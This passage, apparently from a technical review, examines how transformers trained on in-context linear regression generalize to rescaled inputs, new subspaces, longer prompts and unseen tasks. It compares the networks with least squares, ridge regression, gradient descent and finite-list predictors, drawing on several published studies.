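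Garg and colleagues found a much milder effect in 20 dimensions. They multiplied the task weights by factors between 1/3 and 3 and measured the error at 40 examples. They define their error as the squared error divided by d = 20 and mention no further correction for the size of the weights. The last column shows what a linear method with the same error at the original scale would score under that definition:

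| Weights multiplied by | Transformer's error | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.00007 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0054 |

If they also divided by the squared scale, a linear method would score 0.0006 in every row. On either reading, the network is not exactly linear in the targets, but its error never exceeds 3% of the average squared output, so it handles larger weights far better than larger inputs.

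The training distributions may explain why tripling the scale reduces accuracy so much more in the one-dimensional experiment, where the error rises from 0.000009 to 0.62. Its coefficients and inputs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so no training output is larger than 2. Garg's weights and inputs are Gaussian, so the outputs have no upper limit, and a few in every thousand training outputs already reach 13, a typical size after the weights are tripled.

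A network trained on several noise levels should fail the scaling test even if it is Bayes-optimal. In the example with ten inputs of 1, the best estimate of the weight was 0.86 when the squared deviations added up to 18. Multiplying all the outputs by 1.22 raises that sum to 27, which makes the higher noise level more likely. The best estimate then falls to 0.69, whereas a linear method would raise it to 1.06. Bayes-optimality can't explain a failure by the networks in the three scaling experiments, because they were all trained without noise. Once the context determines the function, the best predictor for their training data is least squares, which is linear in the targets.

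## What happens when the data leave the training subspace or the prompt grows longer?

A trained transformer cannot accept inputs of a new width, because its first linear map takes a list of exactly d numbers. To change the dimension of the problem, researchers therefore vary how many directions the data span. For example, if every input in a prompt has the form (a, a), the inputs have two coordinates but lie on one line, so the regression problem is one-dimensional.

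Minimum-norm least squares needs no adjustment when the inputs lie in a subspace. If the hidden weights are (2, 1) and the only example is the input (1, 1) with output 3, it returns the weights (1.5, 1.5). These are wrong, but they give the right output for every input on the line through (1, 1) and the origin. The same is true of larger subspaces in any orientation, so a network that runs minimum-norm least squares should work in all of them.

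### Fewer directions than in training

Garg and colleagues trained their network on inputs that filled all 20 dimensions, then tested it on inputs from random 10-dimensional subspaces. Its normalised error was 0.036 after 10 examples, 0.0014 after 20 and 0.00057 after 40. Least squares has no error once it has seen 10 examples. The network's error after 20 examples was 0.02 on ordinary prompts, so it benefits from inputs that span fewer dimensions, much as least squares does.

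With 11 to 20 examples, the inputs in this test are linearly dependent, meaning some are combinations of the others. Random inputs that fill 20 dimensions are never dependent at those lengths. Garg and colleagues conclude that the network has a valid way to orthogonalise the inputs, that is, to separate what each one adds from what the others already cover. But gradient descent would pass this test without orthogonalising anything, because its weight estimate starts at zero and every step adds a combination of the inputs to it.

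The test does count against a single fixed step size. The researchers kept the average squared length of the inputs at 20, which doubles the variance in each direction the inputs occupy. With very long prompts, the best single linear layer would therefore make the weights in those directions twice as large as they should be, and its error would be the same as if it always predicted zero. Repeating the same step would only flip the sign of the error each time.

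The curriculum complicates the comparison because early training included 10-dimensional inputs with 21 pairs per prompt, so linearly dependent inputs were not entirely new to the network. However, those inputs always lay along the same coordinate axes, whereas the test used random orientations. In 20 dimensions, networks trained without the curriculum were about as robust in most tests as those trained with it.

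Garg and colleagues also tested queries perpendicular to every input in the context. The examples then contain no information about the answer, so the best prediction is zero, which gives a normalised error of 1. The network's error was close to 1, even with only 0.2 million parameters. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all predict exactly zero here, so the result cannot distinguish between them. It does distinguish them from a nearest-neighbour method, which would have copied irrelevant labels.

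### Directions missing from training

Hill and colleagues instead trained on few directions and tested on new ones. They split the 20-dimensional space at random into two perpendicular subspaces of ten dimensions each. The training prompts had 40 examples and no noise, with standard Gaussian inputs projected onto the first subspace. The weight vectors could point in any direction.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | Least squares exact after | Transformer |
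|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 dimensions (Garg) | Random 10-dimensional subspaces | 10 examples | Low error |
| One 10-dimensional subspace (Hill) | The same subspace | 10 examples | Low error, but above least squares |
| One 10-dimensional subspace (Hill) | The orthogonal subspace | 10 examples | Fails |
| One 10-dimensional subspace (Hill) | All 20 dimensions | 20 examples | Fails |

The orthogonal test is fairer to gradient descent than tripling the inputs, because inputs in the two subspaces have the same lengths and variances. Gradient descent with a fixed step size, ridge regression and Newton's method would each make the same average error in both subspaces. The transformer's failure on this test is therefore evidence that it doesn't use any of these methods in their plain forms.

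A network might also have learned to discard the directions that never appeared in training. Least squares on the discarded version of the inputs would give perfect answers on training prompts, so the training loss cannot penalise it. To test this, Hill and colleagues blended the familiar and unfamiliar parts of each input,

xₜ = t · (familiar part) + (1 − t) · (unfamiliar part),

and compared the network with least squares on inputs projected back onto the training subspace. Projected least squares treats the contribution of the unfamiliar part as noise in the labels. At t = 0.5 and with 40 examples, its expected error is about two-thirds of the average squared output. The network's error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0, but it did not follow the error of projected least squares. The new directions must therefore affect its predictions in some other way.

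In a companion experiment, the inputs filled all 20 dimensions and only the weight vectors were restricted to a 10-dimensional subspace. The network again predicted well when the weights came from the training subspace and failed when they came from the orthogonal subspace. Networks trained with weights in 5 or 15 dimensions also failed on unrestricted weights. When the weights came from the training subspace, each network's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of that subspace. Ordinary least squares needs 20 examples whatever the subspace, so these networks had learned to use the restriction. Adding label noise during training on restricted inputs did not prevent the failure on the orthogonal subspace.

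### Are the new directions only read in badly?

These failures might come from the first linear map, which reads the network's inputs, rather than from later computation. With plain gradient descent, every update to this map is a combination of training tokens, so it cannot change how the map treats a direction perpendicular to all of them. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each entry of the update separately. This can change how the map treats such directions, even though the training loss does not depend on it.

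The model had slight exposure to the missing directions during training. Labels enter through the same map as the inputs, in the form (y, 0, …, 0), so they cover one direction that is usually outside the training subspace. The curriculum also set some input coordinates to zero during the first 30,000 of 500,000 steps. If this happened after the projection, as the description suggests, it moved the early inputs out of the subspace. The objection still applies to the remaining 94% of training.

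A single linear attention layer predicts xᵀB Σ yᵢxᵢ, and training on inputs from one subspace determines only what B does within that subspace. The rest of B has no effect on the training loss and keeps its initial values. A layer that provably takes a preconditioned gradient step would therefore also fail on inputs orthogonal to that subspace. Hill and colleagues' test does not rule out gradient descent with a learned preconditioner, although they say that gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalize.

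An exact solver behind a badly trained input map would behave differently. Suppose the training inputs have the form (x₁, 0), the hidden weights are (2, 1), and the network compresses each input into one number, z = x₁ + 0.3x₂, before running exact least squares on z. The 0.3 is arbitrary because x₂ was always zero in training.

- **Orthogonal inputs.** The input (0, 1) has output 1 and gives z = 0.3, so least squares finds a slope of 3.33. The query (0, 2) gives z = 0.6 and a prediction of 2, which is correct.
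- **Inputs in the full space.** The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have outputs 2 and 1 and give z = 1 and z = 0.3, so the slope is 2.11. The query (0, 1) gets a prediction of 0.63 instead of 1.

The arbitrary factor does not affect exact least squares as long as all inputs share it, but it changes how fast gradient descent progresses. Shrinking z to 0.3 of its normal size cuts each step's progress to 9% of normal. A bad input map would explain a failure in the full space whatever the solver, but a failure on orthogonal inputs suggests that the later layers are not an exact solver. This inference assumes that those layers can use all the new directions, which training does not guarantee.

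The experiment with restricted weights addresses the objection more directly. Every input direction appeared in training there, so the input map could have adjusted to all of them, and the network still failed. But that failure has a simpler explanation, because even a network that had learned its training distribution perfectly would fail this test. When the weights lie in a known subspace, the best method for the training data is least squares within that subspace. On a task whose weights lie in the orthogonal subspace, that method fits ten irrelevant coordinates to the labels. With 40 examples, its expected squared error is 13.4, compared with 10 for always predicting zero.

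Hill and colleagues also recovered the implied weights of a network trained with restricted weights. Their average length was 0.35 within the training subspace and 0.04 outside it, which fits this explanation. (A typical training weight vector has a length of about 3.1, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the implied weights than to their size.)

Transformers also fail when the inputs are rescaled, which introduces no new directions, so an untrained input map cannot be the only cause of failure. Hill and colleagues confirmed these failures with scale factors from 0.5 to 10, and found that training on factors of 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced the problem.

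None of these experiments isolates the layers between the input map and the readout. A further experiment could freeze those layers, retrain only the input map on the new directions, and check whether accuracy returns.

### A signature in the last layer

Hill and colleagues looked for traces of the failure in the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the 41 input tokens' vectors from just before the final readout. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these vectors, ranked by how much of the vectors' total size each direction accounts for.

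On prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated, and they were nearly the same for every prompt. The researchers call this stable pair a spectral signature. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace or the full space, the size was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

To turn it into a test, they computed a standard pair of directions from 20 pooled prompts and measured how closely each new prompt's pair matched it. They then fitted a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts:

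| Network trained on | Training-subspace prompts inside the region | Orthogonal prompts inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| The training subspace only | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The second network was trained on both kinds of prompt and showed the signature on both, so the signature depends on what a network was trained on rather than on the subspace itself.

The signature is closely linked to the prediction, which is the inner product of the last vector with a fixed readout vector. On familiar prompts, the two leading directions accounted for about 90% of the readout vector's squared length, and the next eight for less than 1%. On orthogonal prompts, the shares were 35% and 39%, so the readout drew on directions that normally contribute almost nothing. When everything outside the two standard directions was discarded, the mean squared change in the restricted network's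 predictions was 0.195. That is about 2% of the average squared output in the training subspace, but an accurate network's errors are much smaller than that, so the other directions must still contribute small corrections.

Two stable directions do not indicate any particular algorithm. The last layer only has to pass one number to a fixed readout, so any network that does this cleanly should have final vectors that vary mainly along the readout direction. GPT-2 networks also normalise the length of these vectors, so when one component grows, another must shrink. This could explain why there are two leading directions instead of one, whatever method the earlier layers use.

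Prompts with a weaker signature also had larger errors. However, the researchers calculated this correlation over familiar and orthogonal prompts together, so the difference between the two groups could produce it even if the signature and the error were unrelated within each group. They also did not restore the signature on an unfamiliar prompt to see whether the prediction improved. The signature can therefore help detect unfamiliar prompts, although about one in five orthogonal prompts would pass as familiar. It does not explain why the network fails on unfamiliar prompts.

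### Longer prompts and the reference algorithms

A prompt can also leave the training distribution by containing more examples than the training prompts did, even if each example is typical of the training data. Doubling the number of examples doubles XᵀX on average, so for a method that sums over examples, a longer prompt resembles a change of scale. Least squares and ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² remain optimal at every length, with the same formulas.

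The result for gradient descent depends on whether the step uses the sum over examples or their average. The table shows the expected normalised error in 20 dimensions without noise, for step sizes tuned to 40 examples:

| Method | 40 examples | 80 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on the sum | 0.34 | 0.55 | 6.3 |
| One step on the average | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| One step, retuned for each length | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
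| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A step on the sum overshoots as the prompt gains examples. If training used N examples, its error is lowest at N + (d + 1)/2 examples and rises after that. The error of a step on the average keeps falling but levels off at 0.12, because the step size still includes the shrinkage that suited 40 examples. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett divide by the length of the current prompt, so the error of their linear layer follows the pattern in the second row. With a fixed divisor, it would follow the pattern in the first.

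He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer linear and softmax attention networks on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. Linear attention kept its fixed divisor of 40, and its error began to rise beyond 40 examples. The error of softmax attention kept falling, whether the network had one head or several.

Softmax has this advantage because the sum of exponentials that it divides by grows with the number of examples. He and colleagues found that networks with two or more heads learn the opposite pairs of heads described earlier, which together approximate

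ŷ = (η/M) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x,

where M is the current number of examples and x̄ is the average input. The division by M happens automatically, but training still fixes the step size η. For 40 examples in five dimensions without noise, their formula gives η ≈ 0.89, so even an endless prompt would leave an error of about 1% of the average squared output. The network works on longer prompts, but it does not become least squares.

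*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) also finds that the best softmax solution for one context length generalizes well to other lengths but poorly to nonlinear tasks.

### Position encodings

Larger transformers can fail on long prompts because of how they encode position, which is unrelated to regression. GPT-2 adds a learned vector, called a position encoding, to each token to mark its place in the sequence. In Garg's format, 41 training pairs fill 82 positions, and the input of a 60th example is at position 119. Training never updates the vector for that position, so it keeps its random initial value. An input direction that never appears in training causes the same kind of problem.

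Panwar and colleagues trained networks on prompts of up to 40 examples, with and without position encodings, for both ordinary and sparse linear regression. Removing the encodings greatly reduced errors on longer prompts but made almost no difference at the training lengths. Least squares ignores the order of the examples, so the network only needs to match each label to its input. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the causal mask provides enough information about position.

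Their result is also evidence against the transformer running repeated gradient steps on the summed loss with a fixed step size. In 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is typically about 105 with 40 examples and 195 with 100, so gradient descent with a step size near the stability limit for 40 examples would diverge with 100.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the role of position encodings more directly. Their networks predicted both the output and its uncertainty, and the researchers measured the gap between the predicted uncertainty and the Bayes-optimal one. They trained on at most 44 examples and tested on up to 100:

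- **Without position encodings,** the predicted uncertainty stayed close to optimal beyond 44 examples.
- **With ordinary encodings,** accuracy dropped sharply beyond 44.
- **With encodings shifted by a random amount in each training prompt,** accuracy improved greatly at positions whose encodings had appeared in training, even though no training prompt was that long.

They conclude that unfamiliar position encodings are the main cause of the failure. They also note that Garg and colleagues and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett both used a GPT-2 implementation that adds position encodings by default, and they suspect that this caused some unexplained jumps in error on long prompts. If a network with these encodings fails on long prompts, the failure is therefore poor evidence about its regression method.

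The pattern is similar outside regression. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) finds that, on a set of reasoning-like tasks, GPT-style networks generalize to longer sequences better without position encodings than with any explicit scheme. But encodings may not fully explain why transformers do worse on longer sequences. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained transformers to simulate simple machines that update a state after each symbol. Randomly shifting the positions during training to cover all the test positions helped on longer sequences, but neither this nor removing the encodings made the networks perfect.

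Shorter prompts can be harder than longer ones. When Liu and colleagues trained networks only on prompts with 45 to 100 examples, accuracy fell on prompts with fewer than 20, even without position encodings. With so few examples, the correct uncertainty depends more on the distribution of tasks and noise, and these networks had never trained on prompts where that distribution mattered as much.

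## Does variety in the training tasks produce a general method?

Training on varied input covariances helped networks handle rescaled inputs, while Hill's network, whose training tasks came from one subspace, failed on tasks from outside it. Both results suggest that networks learn more general methods from more varied data. Researchers test the effect of task variety by training a network on a fixed list of M weight vectors. Every prompt has new inputs and new noise, but its weight vector w always comes from the list. A network that also predicts well for other vectors must be doing more than recognising its training tasks.

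### Two optimal predictors

The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a list averages over the listed vectors and weights each one by how well it fits the context:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖²/2σ²).

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) calls this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, though "finite-list predictor" is a plainer name. If w is instead drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each direction, the optimal predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ².

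Suppose the list contains only the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden vector is (1, 0), and the noise variance is 0.25. The context has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their outputs happen to contain no noise, so they are 1 and 0. The first listed vector fits these outputs exactly, and the second has a total squared error of 2. The odds in favour of the first are therefore exp(2/0.5) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

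Now let the hidden vector be (2, 1), which is not on the list. The outputs are 2 and 1, and the listed vectors have squared errors of 2 and 4. The difference is again 2, so the finite-list predictor returns the same estimate as before:

| Hidden weights | Copies of each example | Finite-list estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), listed | 1 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.80, 0) |
| (2, 1), new | 1 | (0.98, 0.02) | (1.60, 0.80) |
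| (2, 1), new | 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.95, 0.98) |

The finite-list predictor does better than ridge regression on the listed task. On the new task, more examples bring the ridge regression estimate closer to the true vector, while the finite-list estimate converges to the nearest listed vector. For the query (1, 1), the finite-list predictor outputs 1 whatever the context contains, because both listed vectors give 1 for that query, but the correct answer is 3.

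As M grows, the listed vectors fill the space more densely, so the finite-list predictor approaches ridge regression. A match with ridge regression is therefore most informative when the list is short enough that the two predictors clearly differ.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on prompts of up to 16 examples, with eight-dimensional inputs and noise of variance 0.25. When the training list had up to about 64 vectors, the network almost matched the error of the finite-list predictor on listed tasks but did badly on new ones. With longer lists, its error approached that of ridge regression on both kinds of task, and it needed far fewer vectors to get there than the finite-list predictor did.

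To look for a threshold, the researchers doubled and quadrupled the batch size, so the network trained on more prompts from the same list of vectors. This should bring its predictions closer to those of the finite-list predictor. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors it did, and the predictions moved away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors or more, the extra training moved them closer to ridge regression, even on the listed tasks. The threshold was also between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ when the researchers doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

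Beyond this point, the network is less accurate on its training tasks than it could be. With 15 examples, ridge regression has an expected squared error of about 0.3 on top of the noise. The finite-list predictor would almost always identify the right vector among 32,768 from the same examples, so its extra error would be close to zero. A network that fully minimised its training loss would therefore match the finite-list predictor and fail on new tasks.

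This makes the match with ridge regression better evidence than the earlier matches on unlimited tasks, which any model with a low enough training loss would have shown. Here, a model with a low enough loss would not match ridge regression, so the match must come from the architecture or the training process.

Raventós and colleagues tested a version of the finite-list predictor that replaces each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud. It was less accurate than the network, even with the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. This is evidence against the idea that the network stores blurred copies of the listed vectors because it cannot hold so many precisely. The researchers also tested vectors halfway between pairs of listed ones, with their length adjusted to match. With 2⁵ listed vectors, the network did no better on these than the finite-list predictor, but with 2¹⁵ it did as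 well as ridge regression.

The threshold rose only moderately with dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. A list would have to grow exponentially with dimension to cover the space equally densely. With about a million vectors, the network stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the finite-list predictor drifted further from it as the dimension rose.

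The networks' parameters give similar evidence. Networks trained on long lists of weight vectors lay in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, whereas large loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 2¹³ vectors. But the method is general only across weight vectors. The new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution as the list, and the inputs were always standard Gaussian, so these tests do not cover the failures on rescaled or shifted inputs.

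Garg and colleagues found that their network did almost as well with 10,000 distinct vectors as with 32 million. They also limited the number of distinct prompts, so that the inputs repeated along with the vectors. A million prompts, each repeated about 32 times, were almost enough to match training without this limit, and 100,000 still gave non-trivial accuracy.

Garg and colleagues' 10,000 vectors in 20 dimensions are fewer than the threshold of about 2¹⁵ that Raventós and colleagues found in 16 dimensions. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is defined by the effect of further training, and a network can do well on new tasks before reaching it. Garg's data also had no noise, so no listed vector fits the prompt of a new task exactly. Such a prompt could never occur in training, so the training loss does not determine the right answer to it, and a network can be perfectly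 accurate on the list and still do well on new tasks. With Gaussian noise, any listed vector could in principle have produced any prompt, so the optimum for the list also determines the answers to prompts from new tasks.

### General first, specialised later

The threshold number of tasks differs between networks. Raventós and colleagues trained a four-layer network whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because it could then store more vectors. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, lowered the threshold in the eight-layer network but made its predictions worse.

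*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found the change at much shorter lists. It also used eight dimensions and 16 examples, but with half the noise and a two-layer network. By the end of training, the network was close to the finite-list predictor when the list had up to 128 vectors, and close to ridge regression when it had 362 or more.

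The amount of training matters too. With between 16 and 128 vectors, Carroll's networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the finite-list predictor. Their error on new tasks fell and later rose again, a pattern Panwar and colleagues had noticed before. The four-layer network of Raventós and colleagues came closest to ridge regression later in training when the list was longer, with the time growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of vectors. Above 2¹⁰ vectors, the distance to ridge regression fell throughout training.

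A network that matches ridge regression at one checkpoint may therefore stop matching it with further training. It is not obvious why training reaches ridge regression first, since the finite-list predictor has the lower training loss.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Ridge regression has a short description that does not depend on the list. The finite-list predictor is more complex because it needs the whole list, but it fits the training data better. If training favours simple solutions at first and gives more weight to accuracy as data accumulate, ridge regression appears first and the finite-list predictor later replaces it.

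They turn this into a formula for the network's predictions:

prediction = s·(finite-list prediction) + (1 − s)·(ridge prediction), with s = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The weight s depends on the number of training steps N and the list length M through

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the finite-list predictor's training loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimate ΔK by compressing a program for each predictor together with any data it needs, raising each compressed size to a power β, and multiplying the difference by log 2. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 2 the finite-list predictor has a weight of 0.88.

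The formula has only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. For each combination of dimension, context length and network width, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks on lists of 4 to 4,096 vectors. They fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of list length and training time and kept the rest for testing. In linear regression, the formula's predictions matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97.

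An R² that high is easier to reach than it may seem, because both predictors are close to the right answer on listed tasks once the context is long enough. A second comparison provides stronger evidence. The researchers calculated each network's relative distance from the two predictors, which is 0 if the network is identical to ridge regression and 1 if it is identical to the finite-list predictor. These values had a correlation of 0.99 with s, even though the researchers did not fit the formula to them.

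The formula also predicts when a network should switch. Setting η to zero gives

N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the switching time. Longer lists raise ΔK and lower ΔL, so the switching time should grow faster than the list's length. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this prediction for a simpler task, predicting balls drawn from urns, but did not report the same test for regression.

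The account has gaps. The researchers fitted and tested the formula only on prompts from listed tasks, so it does not yet predict errors on new ones. It also applies only after some initial training, since an untrained network resembles neither predictor. At a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula implies they should eventually reach the finite-list predictor. Lowering the learning rate during training helped when one regression experiment used 500 warm-up steps, but not when it used 5,000.

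Carroll and colleagues reached a similar explanation with a different measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient. It estimates a solution's effective number of parameters by measuring how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. For networks trained on short lists, the coefficient increased with the length of the list and passed that of the ridge-like networks at about the point where the temporary ridge phase began. It levelled off for lists of more than 32 vectors, which the explanation did not predict.

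### Does the general method last?

Both accounts imply that a network trained on any finite list of vectors should eventually switch from ridge regression to the finite-list predictor, because that predictor has a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above their threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that with 256 or 512 vectors, the relative distance kept moving towards the finite-list predictor during training, and they present this as a refutation of the earlier result.

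The two sets of measurements can both be right. Suppose the two predictors are a distance of 1 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while its distance from the finite-list predictor falls from 1.1 to 0.9. The network has moved closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues report, but its relative distance has risen from 0.20 to 0.25. The remaining disagreement is about what would happen after much longer training. The main regression runs by Wurgaft and colleagues used about 13 million prompts each. The longest runs by Raventós and colleagues used about a billion and still showed no reversal above the threshold, so a later switch remains an extrapolation.

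A transformer may keep using the general method permanently if it has too many training tasks to memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a different task. They trained two-layer transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, to predict the next state. The networks used separate internal circuits to memorise and to generalise. When the number of chains was between two thresholds, the networks first generalised and later switched to memorising. Generalisation lasted longer as the number approached the upper threshold. Above that threshold, the networks apparently could not encode and retrieve the chains reliably, and Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that they generalise permanently.

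A similar limit in regression would explain why larger networks can have higher thresholds. However, widening the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues did not raise its threshold. The circuits Gibson and colleagues found are also specific to counting transitions between states.

### Similar tasks and different tasks

A long list of weight vectors adds little variety if they all point in nearly the same direction. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied the range of directions. They used ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1 that lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction. These vectors form a cap on a sphere, which becomes the whole sphere at φ = 180°. Each prompt had 50 input-output pairs.

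When the cap's angle was below about 120°, the ten-layer networks did well on new vectors from the cap and worse on vectors outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. Without noise, it came near 120° for networks with two, three or ten layers.

In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to 90° from any given direction, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75%, yet the change came at about the same angle. The change therefore does not seem to depend on the proportion of the sphere that training covers, though Goddard and colleagues have no theory of why it depends on the angle.

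They also report that networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better on the opposite side of the sphere than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training tasks. For narrow caps, that predictor is easy to beat there. Even with a long context, its estimate gets no closer to a new vector than the edge of the cap. For a 45° cap and a vector 175° from its centre, its expected squared error is about 3.3, whereas always predicting zero would give 1. The equal accuracy in all directions above 120° is stronger evidence of a general method.

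Specialising also has benefits. With short contexts, networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks from their own cap, because they could use what those tasks had in common. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall to zero after ten examples.

To study the number and the range of tasks together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 vectors from caps of different sizes. They found three regimes:

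| Training list | New tasks from the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few vectors | Poor | Poor |
| Enough vectors, narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Enough vectors, wide cap | Good | Good |

The boundary for good accuracy on the opposite side ran diagonally across the chart, so whether a network generalises depends on both the number of vectors and the angle. The standard for "good" on that side is loose, since it allows a squared error of up to 0.04, or 4% of the average squared output, which is far above the error of least squares on noiseless data.

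### When one layer covers a whole subspace

For a single linear attention layer, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out exactly how the error depends on the directions in training. Their training vectors come from an r-dimensional subspace, and their test vectors come from another subspace at an angle θ to it. With very long prompts, the expected squared error approaches

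r sin²θ + σ².

The first term arises because the trained layer keeps only the part of its estimate that lies in the training subspace. In two dimensions, if every training vector has the form (a, 0), the layer learns to set the second weight to zero. For a test vector at 30° to the first axis, it recovers the first weight but misses the second, which accounts for sin²30° = 25% of the squared length. At 90° it recovers nothing, which fits the failures Hill reported on weight vectors from an orthogonal subspace.

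If each training vector instead comes from one of two perpendicular subspaces, the layer keeps both and can handle any vector in their combined span, including mixtures that never occurred in training. For example, a layer trained on vectors of the forms (a, 0) and (0, b) also works for (2, 1). Kwon and colleagues prove that the error beyond the noise stays below any chosen δ at every angle if the prompts are long enough. For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, the bound requires prompts with more than 99 examples for δ = 0.5, which is 10% of the average squared output, and more than 1,089 for δ = 0.05.

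This theorem is weaker evidence about the effect of variety than it seems, because the layer's loss is quadratic in w and so depends only on the average of wwᵀ. Two equally likely subspaces give the same average as a single Gaussian distribution that fills their span with half the variance. A single linear layer therefore cannot specialise in the two subspaces, even if doing so would lower the loss.

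With noiseless data, a deeper network could work out which of the two five-dimensional subspaces a task belongs to and recover w from six examples, whereas least squares in the combined span needs ten. Kwon and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2-style network on two such subspaces in 20 dimensions. Given enough examples, its error was close to zero at every angle between the subspaces. This is the more surprising result, because the network generalised to mixtures even though its architecture did not force it to.

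Kwon and colleagues suggest that transformers generalise to new tasks that lie in the span of the training tasks. For deeper networks, that condition is not sufficient. The networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on a 15° cap failed on tasks outside it, even though such a cap contains ten linearly independent vectors and so spans the whole ten-dimensional space.

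## Which tests can tell a general algorithm from a fit to the training data?

Many functions agree on the training distribution and differ elsewhere, so a network's accuracy on familiar prompts cannot show which of them it computes. Suppose every training context contains two perpendicular inputs of squared length 5, such as (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and no noise. XᵀX is then always 5 times the identity, and three different rules make no training error:

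- least squares;
- one gradient step from zero with η = 0.2;
- a rule that returns the least squares weights when the inputs have squared length 5, and zero weights otherwise.

If the hidden weights are (2, 1) and we double the context inputs, the three rules return (2, 1), (8, 4) and (0, 0). The training loss doesn't distinguish between the rules, so only the architecture and the training process can favour one.

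A network trained on Gaussian data can make enormous errors on prompts with tripled inputs without any measurable effect on its loss. The training data could in principle include any prompt, but with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the chance that an ordinary prompt has inputs as large as those of a typical tripled prompt is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that loops several times before it outputs its estimate of the regression weights. Training it with more loops moved its solution closer to a general gradient descent solver and improved its accuracy on unfamiliar data, while its loss on familiar data stayed at zero.

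Garg and colleagues ruled out memorisation and concluded that their network encodes an algorithm for learning linear functions. That is right if "algorithm" means any procedure that extracts w from the prompt, but all three rules above also meet that definition.

### Three positions

One argument for the view that the network runs a known algorithm is that this short description covers many separate findings. For example, Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting ridge penalty was the optimal one at every noise level they tried, and there are proofs that transformers can run the standard methods. If the view is right, the network should work wherever the algorithm works, which is close to the standard of generality that Liu and colleagues set for numerical algorithms. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, describes a specific version of the view, in which each layer performs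 one gradient step, as "still-debated".

**The network runs a general procedure with constants tuned to its training data.** The constants might be a step size, a penalty or a matrix. The single linear attention layer is a proven example, and training on squared error favours such tuning in larger networks too. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks whose weights had covariance Σ and varied much more in some directions than in others. The network's implied weights were close to the vector w that minimises wᵀΣ⁻¹w among those that fit the context perfectly, not to the minimum-norm solution. The prompt doesn't specify Σ, so the network must have stored it during training.

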